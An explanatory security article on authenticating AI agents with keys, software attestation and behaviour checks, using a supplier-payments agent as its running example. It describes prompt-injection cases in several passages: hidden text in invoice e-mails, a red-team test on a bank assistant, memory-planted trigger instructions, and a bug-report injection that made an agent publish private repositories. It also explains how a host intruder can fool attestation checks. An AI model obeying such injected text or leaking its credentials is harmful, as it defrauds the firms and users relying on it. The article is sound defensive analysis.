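# Multi-factor authentication for AI agents: checking identity, integrity and behaviour

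## Authentication factors and the parts of an AI agent

Multi-factor authentication requires two or more different kinds of proof of identity before granting access to a service. An employee logging in to a company network, for example, types a password and then a code from a phone. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools to carry out a task, now also log in to services, and some of them can move money. Agents have no phones or fingerprints, so a service that wants several kinds of proof from them must instead use a cryptographic key, evidence that nobody has altered the agent's software, or the way the agent behaves.

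Standards bodies are still working out what those proofs should be. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asking the public what counts as strong authentication for an agent and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

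### Authentication, authorization and the human factors

Authentication is meant to establish who or what is asking for access. Under the definition in NIST's *Glossary*, the claimant (whoever is trying to log in) must show that they hold and control at least one authenticator, such as a password or a security key, that is tied to a particular account. This is less than proving who they are, because the service still has to infer that the claimant owns the account and isn't acting on someone else's orders.

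Authorization is the separate decision about what the claimant may do. A bank can be certain that a request comes from a junior clerk and still refuse to let the clerk move a million euros. The bank here is the relying party, the service that decides whether to accept the claimant. A relying party may check the claimant's identity itself or rely on another organisation's check.

Evidence of a person's identity comes in three kinds, or factors: something you know (a password), something you have (a phone or a card) and something you are (a fingerprint). A second factor helps because the attacker has to defeat it in a different way. In an example from NIST's *Back to basics*, a thief has to steal both the password and the phone, and the owner will probably notice that the phone is missing. A second password adds much less, because a fake login page that captures the first can also capture the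 second. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* therefore counts a PIN and a password, both things the user knows, as one factor. For agents as well as people, how an attacker would defeat the evidence matters more than how many pieces of it there are.

The three human categories fit AI agents poorly. NIST wrote its guidelines for human subjects. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and technology for identifying agents, argues that an agent has no equivalent of a body. It also argues that anyone with access can make unlimited copies of an agent's software, model or key, and that these copies are cryptographically indistinguishable from the original. It concludes that behaviour cannot serve as a sign of identity, because the same prompt may lead to different actions on different occasions.

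Randomness in an agent's actions doesn't by itself rule out behaviour as an authentication factor. People's typing also varies from one login to the next, yet NIST lists keystroke cadence and typing speed among human biometrics. Randomness makes any single action weak evidence, but only measurement can show whether a pattern over many actions is strong evidence.

### What an agent consists of

For example, a manufacturing firm might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The payments agent reads invoices that arrive by e-mail, compares them with the firm's purchase orders, and can instruct the firm's bank to release the money. The bank, which is the relying party, receives a request in the agent's name to pay a supplier €8,000 and has to decide whether to act on it.

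The agent's central part is a language model, which is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are fixed during training. The model takes in text and produces text. It has no lasting record of the firm or of yesterday's invoices. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, states that a model keeps nothing between calls "beyond what the caller puts back into a bounded prompt".

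Text is turned into a payment outside the model, mostly by the harness, the ordinary software that surrounds it. When an invoice comes in, the harness assembles a block of text for the model. The text starts with the system prompt, which holds the firm's standing instructions, such as to pay only invoices that match a purchase order. The harness then adds descriptions of the available tools, any relevant notes from the agent's memory, and the invoice. The model replies in a prescribed format that names a tool and what to do with it, such as looking up a certain purchase order. The harness checks that the agent has permission, runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model requests the payment tool or stops.

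Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, describe an agent as a model plus a harness, and divide the harness into six components: the observation interface, the context manager, the control loop, the action interface, the store of past state, and a layer for verification and governance. They make this division because the model does not itself determine what it can observe, which actions it may take or how its mistakes are caught. "Harness" here means every part of the system except the model, a usage that *Inference after coding agents* (2026) also describes as common.

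For checking an agent's identity, the harness is better defined narrowly, as the program code that runs the loop, with the system prompt, tools and memory treated as separate parts. Different people can change those other parts by different routes, and a check of the code alone would miss those changes. An administrator at the firm can rewrite the system prompt in a settings page, while a supplier may change a tool by shipping an update. Memory changes during normal work and may include content from strangers' e-mails.

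The remaining three parts are the host machine, the model and the agent's credentials. The host machine is the computer, often rented in a data centre, on which the harness runs. The model often runs on the servers of the company that sells access to it, in which case the firm cannot inspect the weights. The credentials are the keys and tokens that the harness presents to the mail server and the bank. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys. If the payments agent shares a key with the firm's other programs, the bank cannot tell which one is making a request.

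Finally, there is the person or firm the agent acts for. An agent has no legal personality, so someone else must answer for the €8,000. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on identity for agents, therefore recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

### Hashes, signatures and tokens

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. If the function is good, nobody can feasibly construct a file that produces a chosen hash, or find two different files that produce the same one. If the firm records the hash of its approved system prompt and someone later changes a word, the new hash will not match. A match shows that the file is the approved one, though the firm may still have been wrong to approve it.

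Public-key signatures use a pair of mathematically related keys. The holder signs data with the private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Suppose the firm registers the payments agent's public key with the bank, and the agent signs an instruction to pay €8,000. If someone raises the amount to €80,000 before the instruction reaches the bank, the bank's signature check will fail.

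Even if an instruction is signed, an eavesdropper can record it and send it again, which is called a replay attack. To prevent this, the bank usually sends a nonce, a value it never reuses with the same key, and requires the agent to sign it along with the instruction. The bank can then reject a replayed instruction because its signature covers an old nonce.

Many agents use a weaker credential called a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that anyone who holds a copy of such a token can use it. It sets out the rules for bearer tokens in OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to services. Agents are a poor place to keep these tokens because they carry them between tools and across networks. NIST also warns that organisations often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

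Proof of possession requires the agent to send a signature along with its token. In the version that Otsuka and colleagues describe, the agent creates a new signature for each request, covering details that include the request's address, the time and a nonce. A thief who finds the token in a log file cannot produce that signature without the private key. The protection therefore depends on keeping the key secret. Even then, an intruder who controls the host machine may not need to copy the key, because the agent's own software will sign whatever the intruder submits.

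### Four meanings of "the same agent"

Suppose the bank wants to confirm that this morning's request comes from the same agent the firm registered last month. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of non-human identity, and the meaning of "the same agent" depends on which kind the bank checks. They call the second kind "agent" identity, but "configuration" is clearer because "agent" already names the whole program.

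| Sense of identity | What it refers to | Typical evidence | How long it lasts | In the payments example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, their architecture and origin | A hash of the weights; a model card (a published description) | Until retraining | A model that many other firms may also use |
| Configuration | System prompt, persona and access to tools | A hash of the system prompt; an agent card (a description of the agent and its skills) | A session or task | The firm's payment rules and the agent's access to the payment tool |
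| Running process, or workload | One execution on one machine | A short-lived certificate | Briefly, while the process runs | The copy handling this morning's invoices |
| Delegated authority | Permission from a person or organisation | An access token that records the grant | As long as the grant | The firm's permission to pay its suppliers |

An agent's model, configuration, running process and delegated authority often change independently. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the payments agent keeps the same configuration and authority. At the end of the quarter, the firm might start twenty copies of the agent to clear a backlog, so that one configuration runs in twenty processes. If the finance director withdraws the agent's permission to pay, the software keeps running unchanged but is no longer authorised to release money. Delegated authority differs in kind from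 the other three, as Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge, because it is a grant that a model, configuration or process can hold.

So the bank has to know which kind of sameness it cares about, because the available evidence may establish a different kind. A model card describes a model but gives no cryptographic assurance that it is the model now running. A process certificate can be very strong evidence that the bank is connected to a recognised process, but it doesn't show what instructions that process is following. This is Otsuka and colleagues' main criticism of current methods, which they say authenticate the "container" but not its content. They place most identity-related weaknesses at the configuration level, where an attacker can subvert the prompt, steal the credentials or abuse the tools without altering the model.

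### Three things that could be wrong with a request

Return to the request for €8,000, and suppose that it is fraudulent. There are three main ways in which it could have come about.

A thief who has copied the agent's bearer token can send requests to the bank from any computer, even when the real agent is not running. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote, explains that this is easy when keys never change, when several agents share them, or when their owners protect them badly.

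The request could also have come from the firm's own agent after somebody had altered it. The same guidance describes an imaginary procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow and gains the agent's privileges, including the power to approve payments. The attack triggers no alarm, and the logs look legitimate because every action took place under a trusted identity. Proof of possession does not help here because the key and signature are genuine. Comparing the tool's hash with the approved value could expose the compromise, but only if the attacker changed the tool's code and someone was measuring it.

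In the remaining case, the key is genuine and the software is as the firm approved it, but the agent has been misled. The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. This works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and may follow text in the data as if it were an instruction. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, demonstrated the attack on the assistant in a large digital bank's app. They sent €0.02 to a customer's account with a crafted message in the description field. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the message with the other records, which let the testers deliver a convincing phishing attack. They didn't need malware or access to the customer's device.

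A payments agent is more exposed than that assistant because its job is to read documents from outsiders and it can make payments. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the firm Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. The e-mails, sent mostly to financial controllers, carried false invoices for around $88,000 and posed as messages from the target company's own founders or chief executive. To a person they looked like ordinary invoice fraud, but they also contained invisible text addressed to any AI agent that might be reading the mail. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a similar tactic on the open web, where the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

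Checks on the key and the software cannot detect a misled agent, because nothing is wrong with either. The system has to check the request itself, which might name an unfamiliar bank account or cite an invoice with no purchase order. One of the three cases can also lead to another. For example, hidden instructions might induce the payments agent to reveal its bearer token, and the next false request would then come from the thief's computer.

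## Deciding what counts as a separate factor

Suppose the bank decides that a bearer token alone is too weak for an €8,000 payment and asks the firm for a second proof. The firm's engineers could offer another password, a signature from a security chip, the network address of the agent's machine, a report on its software or a manager's approval. Some of these would stop a thief who already has the token, but others would only lengthen the login.

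To count as a separate factor, a piece of evidence should pass four tests:

1. Relevance: it bears on who or what is asking.
2. Separation: an attacker who has defeated the other factors has not thereby defeated this one.
3. Freshness: it concerns the present request and is not a recording of an earlier one.
4. Checkability: the relying party can check it without taking the agent's word.

### How the tests work

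Facts about what an agent is allowed to do don't count as factors because they aren't relevant to authentication. A payment limit and a list of approved suppliers help the bank decide whether to pay, but a thief can also ask for a small payment to an approved supplier. What an agent is matters as much as who it is because, unlike a clerk who receives new instructions, an agent with a rewritten system prompt can become a different program that the bank never agreed to deal with.

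The payment-card industry has a strict version of the separation test. The PCI Security Standards Council (2018), which writes the industry's security rules, requires that obtaining one factor not give access to another, and that breaking one leave the others intact and secret. American Banker's *PCI's breach-era authentication standards are complex but necessary* describes two arrangements that can break this rule: a company network password that also opens the e-mail account receiving the one-time code, and a laptop login password that also unlocks the certificate stored on the laptop. The council has since replaced its 2017 guidance on multi-factor authentication, according to its *PCI SSC Releases New Guidance on Authentication and Cryptography*, so firms that handle card data should use the newer document.

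Whether two proofs are separate also depends on how the attacker gets in. A thief who finds the agent's token in a log file gets only the token, while an intruder on the agent's machine may get everything on it.

A nonce is enough for a signature to pass the freshness test, but other evidence can become outdated without anyone noticing. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated a network of organisations whose agents call on one another. Their system checks an agent's model, tools and prompt when a request first enters the network, but doesn't repeat the check on agents that the request reaches later. Even a recent check can be out of date, because prompt injection can change an agent's behaviour after an authorization check has succeeded (*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, 2026). The bank therefore has to decide how much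 time to allow between the evidence and the payment.

The bank can't check which model the agent is running just by asking it, because an impostor could give the same answer. A signed report is better, but only if the attacker can't control the signer. In the software that Nguyen and Husain released, the machine running the agent produces the report on the agent's model and prompt, so an intruder who controls the machine can falsify it. Every check eventually depends on trusting someone. With a security chip, that is the manufacturer, as Ganesan (2026) acknowledges in *Agent Authenticator*, which proposes a design for hardware-based agent credentials. A chip manufacturer is usually much harder to compromise than an agent.

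*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current rules for authenticating people, also requires an authenticator to contain a secret, a condition worth applying to agents. A fingerprint is not a secret, so it counts only when used with a physical device. The hash of an approved system prompt is not a secret either, and an impostor who knows it can repeat it. An agent's usual behaviour is also not secret, because anyone who deals with the agent can observe it. Evidence about software or behaviour becomes useful when it accompanies a signature that an impostor cannot make, so a scheme for agents has to start from a key.

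### Sorting the candidates

| Candidate | Main weakness under the four tests | What to treat it as |
|---|---|---|
| API key plus one-time-code seed on one host | Separation: one break-in yields both | A single factor |
| Hardware-held key | Separation: an intruder on the host can use it, though not copy it | An identity factor |
| Cloud location data | Separation: every program on the machine shares it | A risk signal |
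| Attestation | Checkability: the signing key must be out of the attacker's reach | An integrity factor |
| Behavioural fingerprint | Separation: an impostor may rent the same model | Supporting evidence |
| Co-signature by a second agent | Relevance: the second agent must know who sent the request | A factor, if the second agent has its own key and host |
| A person's approval | Relevance: it identifies the person, not the agent | Authorization of one action |
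| Short-lived token | Separation: anyone who passes the earlier check receives it | A limit on damage |

An API key is a fixed secret string that a program sends with its requests. A one-time code is a short number that a program computes from the time and a stored secret called the seed. When a person logs in, the seed is on their phone and the password is in their head. An agent's harness has to read both secrets unattended, so they easily end up on the same disk. In the 2025 "s1ngularity" attack, which Ganesan describes, malicious versions of a software package collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, an average of more than two per machine. Similar malware would collect the seed along with the API key.

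Moving the seed to another server helps only if that server checks something else before it releases a code. Otherwise an intruder can request a code just as the agent would. A person's smart card can count as two factors when a PIN unlocks it, but an agent's harness would have to keep the PIN in a file beside the card, where the same intruder could read it.

Malware that reads every file on the disk still cannot copy a key held in a security chip, because the chip signs data on request and never releases the key. At the highest of three assurance levels, the companion volume on authenticators in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) requires a key that nobody can export, but still requires two distinct factors. One reason to require more than the key is that malware on the host can use the chip to sign data. Ganesan's design, which has not yet been built,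 would refuse requests from programs that the key-holding software had not started, but an intruder with administrator rights could defeat that check. Adding an API key on the same machine would not help, since an intruder who can use the chip can almost certainly read the file that contains the API key.

Cloud location data includes the region, account and network address of a rented machine. It can expose a thief who uses a copied token from somewhere else, but it does not stop an intruder on the agent's own machine. The 2017 edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* let services use location and device identity to judge risk, but did not accept them as factors. Such data can be more useful when deciding whether to issue the agent a credential. SPIRE, which issues identity certificates to software, checks the cloud provider's data about the machine, the process's user account and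 the hash of its packaged software against registered values. As Otsuka and colleagues explain, this prevents another program on the same machine from getting the agent's certificate just by requesting it.

An attestation is direct evidence of what is making a request. It must include the bank's nonce to show that it is fresh. It must also identify the key that signed the payment request. Otherwise, a thief with a copied key could get a genuine attestation from the firm's healthy machine and attach it to a false request.

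*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating a behavioural fingerprint by recording an agent's decisions, style of interaction, use of computing resources and timing, then measuring how far its current behaviour is from that baseline. The bank can observe the timing and content of payment requests itself, but it would have to take the firm's word for the use of computing resources. The larger problem is that a thief can rent the same commercial model and may also have copied the system prompt, so the impostor could closely resemble the real agent. A bank that has not measured how often such an impostor gets through should not accept a fingerprint in place of a key.

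A co-signature requires a second agent to sign the request too. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* compares three ways of recording that one organisation's agent handed a task to another's. In two of them, only the receiving organisation signs the record, so a thief with that organisation's key can forge a handoff from any sender. The third also requires the sender's signature, which the thief cannot produce.

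That protection disappears if both keys are on one machine, or if the second agent signs whatever it receives. One poisoned invoice might also mislead both agents. The second agent helps with authentication only if it knows something about the requester, perhaps because it assigned the task. If it only compares the amount with a purchase order, it is checking the request, which is useful but is a form of authorization.

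A person's approval raises the same issue more sharply. When a finance director approves an €8,000 payment on her phone, she proves that she accepts it, but not which program drew it up. In Ganesan's design, the approval covers a hash of one specific action, so nobody can reuse it for another payment. A thief with the agent's key would then also need the director's approval. How well this stops a thief depends on whether she reads what she approves, and Ganesan lists approval fatigue among the questions that still need studies.

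Even WorkOS, a company that sells login software, acknowledges in its post *MFA for AI agents* (2026) that short-lived tokens are not a factor in the traditional sense. Lists of agent factors often include them anyway. A thief who holds the agent's key can obtain a new token whenever the old one expires. Short-lived tokens are still worth using because a thief who has copied only the token loses access when it expires, perhaps five minutes later.

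### Six attacks against three kinds of check

A scheme can combine checks on an agent's key (identity), its software (integrity) and its behaviour. Behaviour checks include fingerprints, which help identify the agent making a request, and conduct checks, which compare what a known agent is doing with its usual pattern or assigned task. A conduct check is a check on the request, so strictly speaking it fails the relevance test. It still belongs in the scheme because some attacks leave no other evidence.

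| Attack | Identity | Integrity | Behaviour | Which check should catch it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen key, used from another computer | Misses a copied key | Catches it, if the bank requires a report tied to the agent's machine | May notice unusual requests | Identity: a key that stays in hardware cannot leave with the thief |
| Whole agent copied to another host | Catches it, if the key stays in the original hardware | A check of the software alone misses it, because the files match | Misses a copy that behaves like the original | Identity: the hardware is the one part that the attacker cannot copy |
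| Altered prompt or tool | Misses it | Catches it, if the measurement covers the altered part | May notice changed requests | Integrity: the hash no longer matches the approved value |
| Swapped model | Misses it | Catches it, if a trustworthy party can measure the model | A fingerprint may catch it | Integrity, or a fingerprint where nobody can measure the model |
| Prompt injection | Misses it | Misses it | A conduct check may catch it | Behaviour: only the request is wrong |
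| Compromised host | Misses it, because the intruder can use the key | Catches it only if protected hardware makes the report | A conduct check may catch harmful requests | Integrity, if hardware isolates the agent from the rest of the host |

A plain software check can't detect a copy of the whole agent because every file is the same. If the firm kept the key in an ordinary file, the copy can also sign. Ganesan's design would eventually expose the copy because each signature is sent with a counter number that must always rise. Suppose the real agent last sent 41. The copy sends 42, and when the real agent then also sends 42, the service detects that the number has not risen and revokes the credential. By then the copy has made at least one successful request.

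In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, a swapped model, an altered tool and an edited prompt all passed every identity check because the agent's key and certificate stayed the same. The swapped model was especially hard to notice because it still did the agent's job, and only a comparison with the approved model exposed it. A firm whose model runs on a vendor's servers cannot make that comparison directly, so it has to rely on the vendor's assurance, a report from the vendor's hardware, or a fingerprint.

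Nguyen and Husain state that their integrity check does not defend against prompt injection. Hashing the agent's memory would not help, because memory changes during normal work and so has no fixed approved value to check against. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this. An instruction hidden in a file's comments enters an agent's memory, stays there unnoticed for days, and takes effect when somebody mentions a particular name.

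The conduct check then has to recognise that the resulting request does not fit the task. Checking requests one at a time may not be enough. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* that individually authorized steps can add up to an outcome nobody approved. For example, an agent could make twenty payments, each just under the firm's limit.

An intruder who has compromised the host can defeat several checks at once by using the key, reading any seed or PIN, and making the host report the approved hashes. Ganesan grades the available protection in levels. A separate security chip keeps the key from being copied but does not isolate the host's other software. At the top level, the agent's code runs in a protected part of the processor, and the hardware reports what is running there. Ganesan's threat model excludes an intruder with administrator rights on a developer's machine,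 so designers should not claim that a scheme built on laptops resists one. The intruder cannot tamper with a conduct check at the bank, but a patient intruder can keep the false payments looking ordinary.

To choose a pair of checks, a designer can look for attacks that both would miss. A hardware-held key and an attestation both miss prompt injection, so a payments agent that reads strangers' e-mail also needs a conduct check or a person's approval. A key and a conduct check would not detect a swapped model that still does its job. The designer also cannot multiply the checks' failure rates together, as Huang and colleagues do in their security estimate, because that assumes the checks fail independently, and on a compromised host they may not.

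### The dispute over the name

Specialists disagree about whether to call such a scheme multi-factor authentication (MFA). Pieter Kasselman argued in *MFA vs Multi-Attestation* (August 2025) that MFA is for people and that agents need a different model. He objects that many systems cannot tell an agent from a person, so the agent impersonates an employee, goes through login steps not designed for it, and may then keep the employee's access indefinitely.

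Kasselman argues mainly that establishing who a person is takes effort and money, so organisations issue long-lived credentials and add factors because such credentials are fragile. Software can prove what it is automatically and as often as necessary, with evidence about its code, its hardware, its origin and the system that launched it. Kasselman calls this combination "multi-attestation". A service that receives fresh evidence can issue a short-lived credential, which leaves no long-lived secret for extra factors to protect. A person still uses MFA to delegate a particular task to the agent, which then works under its own identity.

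On this view, an agent is a workload, a running program with its own identity. According to Ganesan, a draft standard that Kasselman co-wrote for the Internet Engineering Task Force also treats agents as workloads. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) does too, but it stresses that their autonomy and links to outside tools raise particular problems of consent and access control.

Huang and colleagues keep the older term, MFA. They propose it for an agent's critical operations and list four checks it may include: a challenge that the agent answers with its private key, a co-signature from another authorized agent or a human operator, a test of whether the agent behaves consistently, and proof of its execution environment. WorkOS also keeps the term, arguing that the principle of several independent proofs still applies when the proofs change.

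The two camps recommend much the same technology. Kasselman's evidence about code and hardware overlaps with Huang and colleagues' proof of the environment, and both he and WorkOS recommend short-lived credentials and delegation by a person. Both approaches have gaps. One intruder may be able to compromise every attestation from a host, so requiring several guarantees no more security than requiring two passwords. Huang and colleagues would respond to unusual behaviour with further identity checks. But a misled agent still has its genuine key and would pass another key challenge, so only a co-signer or a person who examined the request would help.

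NIST has moved towards Kasselman's view of what MFA covers. The 2017 edition of its digital identity guidelines referred to generic "subjects" where possible, to leave open their use for devices. The 2025 edition by Temoshok and colleagues defines a subject as a person and does not explicitly address authentication between machines. Asked whether the guidelines would ever cover identity proofing for AI systems, NIST (2023) replied that their scope was people. But NIST has not ruled out an equivalent for agents. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Releases Overhauled Digital Identity Guidelines to Combat Modern Threats* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, thinks MFA is vastly different for a machine and that agents will need new controls.

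The choice of name can have legal consequences. New York's financial regulator has required MFA for all user access to all information systems since 1 November 2025, according to Mondaq's *NYDFS Releases and Revises Comprehensive Multi-Factor Authentication FAQs*. If an agent counts as a user under such a rule, the firm must give it a second factor, and the easiest way to comply on paper may be to store a one-time-code seed beside the API key. Otherwise, the rule doesn't require MFA for the agent, even if it moves more money than any employee.

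Kasselman is right that an agent should not go through an employee's login. But "multi-factor" is a more useful term in a contract than "multi-attestation", which could describe five reports from the same compromised machine. The card industry's rule for multi-factor authentication already requires that breaking one factor must not break another, and a buyer can hold a vendor to that rule.

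## Giving the agent an identity it can prove

The first factor is the agent's own key, but few organisations yet treat their agents as separate identities. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities, the accounts and credentials that belong to software, which found that businesses already have 144 of them for every human identity.

Agents' tools mostly rely on static secrets. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that offer those tools. Of these, 88% required credentials, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. Open-source projects aren't a sample of what banks run, so these figures are better evidence of what developers publish than of how systems that move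 money work. Ganesan also cites a 2026 survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

Attackers already exploit this. In the 2025 "s1ngularity" attack, malware spread through packages of the build tool Nx and used AI command-line tools already on developers' machines to search for secrets. Shai-Hulud, a worm active in 2025 and 2026, stole access tokens for GitHub and for npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. It then published itself inside packages the victims maintained. Ganesan attributes the worm's success to long-lived publishing tokens that worked from any machine.

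A better credential would not have stopped every such incident. Ganesan describes a 2025 case in which someone planted instructions in a public bug report, and an agent that read it made the contents of private repositories public. The attacker did not need to steal the agent's token, because it already gave the agent access to every repository its user could reach.

### Registering the agent

The Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) is the closest thing to an agreed replacement for static keys. It is a model for giving agents identities and managing what they may do. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the model for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The paper explains how to combine existing protocols and defines no new ones. Its six authors work at companies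 that include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the login provider Okta.

The AIMS proposal calls static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, partly because they don't show which agent is calling, usually last a long time and are awkward to replace. AIMS instead gives each agent a lasting name and a series of short-lived credentials that tie the name to a cryptographic key.

The draft is still changing and is not yet a standard, so a contract that refers to it should specify a version. The last version by Kasselman and colleagues is dated 6 July 2026. The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) then adopted the draft, and by 9 September had replaced it with the group's own document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

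Suppose the manufacturing firm follows the July text for its payments agent. It first gives the agent exactly one identifier. This combines the firm's trust domain (the systems that rely on the firm's own issuer of credentials) with a path within it, such as "payments/invoices". The identifier must not change while the identity exists, because permissions and logs refer to it.

SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software, defines a widely used form of this identifier, and SPIRE issues the matching credentials. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, an administrator creates a registration entry that lists the properties a process must have to receive a given identifier. For the payments agent, the entry might require the process to run on a particular group of rented machines under a particular user account.

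A registration entry describes a process, not the person responsible for it. The working group's charter, reproduced in IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse) Internet Drafts*, also excludes personal identities from its scope. The firm should therefore keep its own record of the agent's owner and update it when that person leaves. When the agent acts for someone, AIMS identifies the agent as the client and the user as the subject in the access token. The bank can then record that the payments agent requested €8,000 on the finance director's behalf.

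### Issuing the credential

SPIRE has a central server and a small program on each machine. The documentation calls this program an agent, but "helper" avoids confusion with the AI agent. On a machine rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the helper and server issue a credential as follows:

1. Node check: the helper obtains a document from AWS that identifies the machine and sends it to the server. The server asks AWS whether the document is genuine.
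2. The server gives the helper an identity of its own and sends it only the registration entries that apply to that machine.
3. The helper creates a key pair for each entry and asks the server to certify the public key. The server signs a certificate that links the key to the identifier, and the helper stores it.
4. Process check: the payments agent's harness asks the helper for its identity. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, then looks up properties such as its user account and file path.
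5. If these match the registration entry, the helper hands over the identity document and the private key. SPIFFE calls the document an SVID.

The harness doesn't need a password to obtain its first credential, so no password has to be stored in a configuration file. The evidence of identity comes from AWS and the machine's operating system. On a machine outside the cloud, the helper can instead use a key in a security chip or a single-use join token that an administrator creates.

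An intruder with administrator rights on the payments machine can pass both checks, so they do not work as two separate factors. The node check succeeds because the machine is a genuine AWS machine, and the process check succeeds because the intruder can start a process under the right user account. The intruder still cannot obtain the identities of agents that run elsewhere, because the server sends each helper only the entries for its own machine.

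The format of the identity document also matters. Kasselman and colleagues list three SPIFFE formats, one of which, the JWT-SVID, is only a bearer credential. Agents can therefore "use SPIFFE", as a vendor might say, without proving possession of a key, so the buyer should ask which format they use.

### Proving possession on each request

IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) defines two credentials for proving an agent's identity, a certificate for the connection and an identity token for the individual request. Neither credential is secret. The agent proves its identity by making a fresh signature with the matching private key. Methods for doing this differ mainly in what the signature covers.

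**Mutual TLS** authenticates both ends of a connection. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, normally only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client presents one too. The payments agent and the bank exchange fresh random values and certificates, and each signs a hash of the messages so far. The bank checks that an issuer it trusts signed the agent's certificate, then checks the agent's signature against the public key in that certificate. A thief who has copied the certificate but not the private key cannot sign the new exchange, and a recorded signature fails because it covers old random values.

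Under mutual TLS, the agent doesn't sign each payment separately, because the encrypted connection protects everything sent through it. The protection covers only that connection, and many organisations put a proxy in front of their services that closes it and opens a new one to the payment system. Kasselman and colleagues warn that the payment system may then be unable to link the request to the agent's certificate. Public services also rarely advertise mutual TLS. When API Evangelist scanned its catalogue of programming interfaces in August 2026, only thirteen providers declared it in their technical descriptions, although others may support it without declaring it.

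**DPoP**, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, protects OAuth access tokens. When the agent asks the bank's authorization server for a token, it sends its public key and a signature made with the matching private key. The server puts a hash of the public key into the token. Each later request carries the token and a new proof, in which the agent signs the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The server can also require the proof to include a nonce.

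A thief who copies the token from a log can create another key pair and sign a valid proof with it, but the bank will reject the request because the hash of the thief's public key won't match the hash in the token. Copying an old proof as well doesn't help for long, because the bank can reject any proof whose number it has already seen or whose time is too far in the past.

**WIMSE proof tokens** apply a similar idea to the agent's identity token. They developed from a "DPoP-inspired" option in Campbell's *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload* (2025). The issuer signs the identity token, which contains the agent's identifier and public key. The agent signs a proof token for each request. *WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) specifies this token in detail. The proof token includes the address of the service, an expiry time minutes or seconds away, a unique number, and a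 hash of the identity token. If the request carries other tokens about the user or the transaction, the proof token must include their hashes too.

The recipient validates the identity token, takes the public key from it, and uses that key to check the proof's signature. It then checks that the proof is addressed to it, that the proof has not expired, and that every hash matches. A copied identity token fails because the thief cannot sign a proof for it. A proof captured on its way to the purchase-order database fails at the payment service, which has a different address.

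The proof token leaves much of the request unsigned, including the body. A malicious proxy that receives the instruction to pay €8,000 can change the amount to €80,000 and forward the original proof, which will still be valid. Campbell and Schwenkschuster state that the proof gives no protection against an actively malicious intermediary. DPoP doesn't cover the body either.

One remedy is for the agent to sign the request with HTTP message signatures, which in the WIMSE version cover the method, the path and query, a hash of the body and the identity token. The other is to send a transaction token with the request. This is a short-lived token that an issuer ties to one transaction and that can state the transaction's amount. The proof token includes a hash of the transaction token, so the proxy cannot replace the transaction token. If the proxy changes the amount in the request, a payment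 service can detect this by comparing it with the amount in the transaction token.

| Method | What the agent signs | Why a copied credential fails | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | The opening exchange of this connection | The thief cannot sign a new exchange | Requests after a proxy has ended the connection |
| DPoP | Method, address, time, unique number, hash of the access token | The thief's key does not match the hash in the token | The body and the query |
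| WIMSE proof token | Address, expiry, unique number, hashes of the accompanying tokens | The thief cannot sign with the key named in the identity token | The method, the body and the query |
| HTTP message signature (WIMSE version) | Method, path and query, hash of the body, identity token | The thief cannot sign with the key named in the identity token | Any part of the request that the agent leaves out of the signature |

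Replay also remains possible in some systems that use proof tokens. Campbell and Schwenkschuster recommend, but don't require, that the recipient remember each proof's unique number until the proof expires. If a large bank's servers don't share their lists of these numbers, an attacker who can choose the server could present the same proof to several of them. Campbell and Schwenkschuster therefore require an encrypted connection or another secure channel, and forbid software from logging raw proofs by default.

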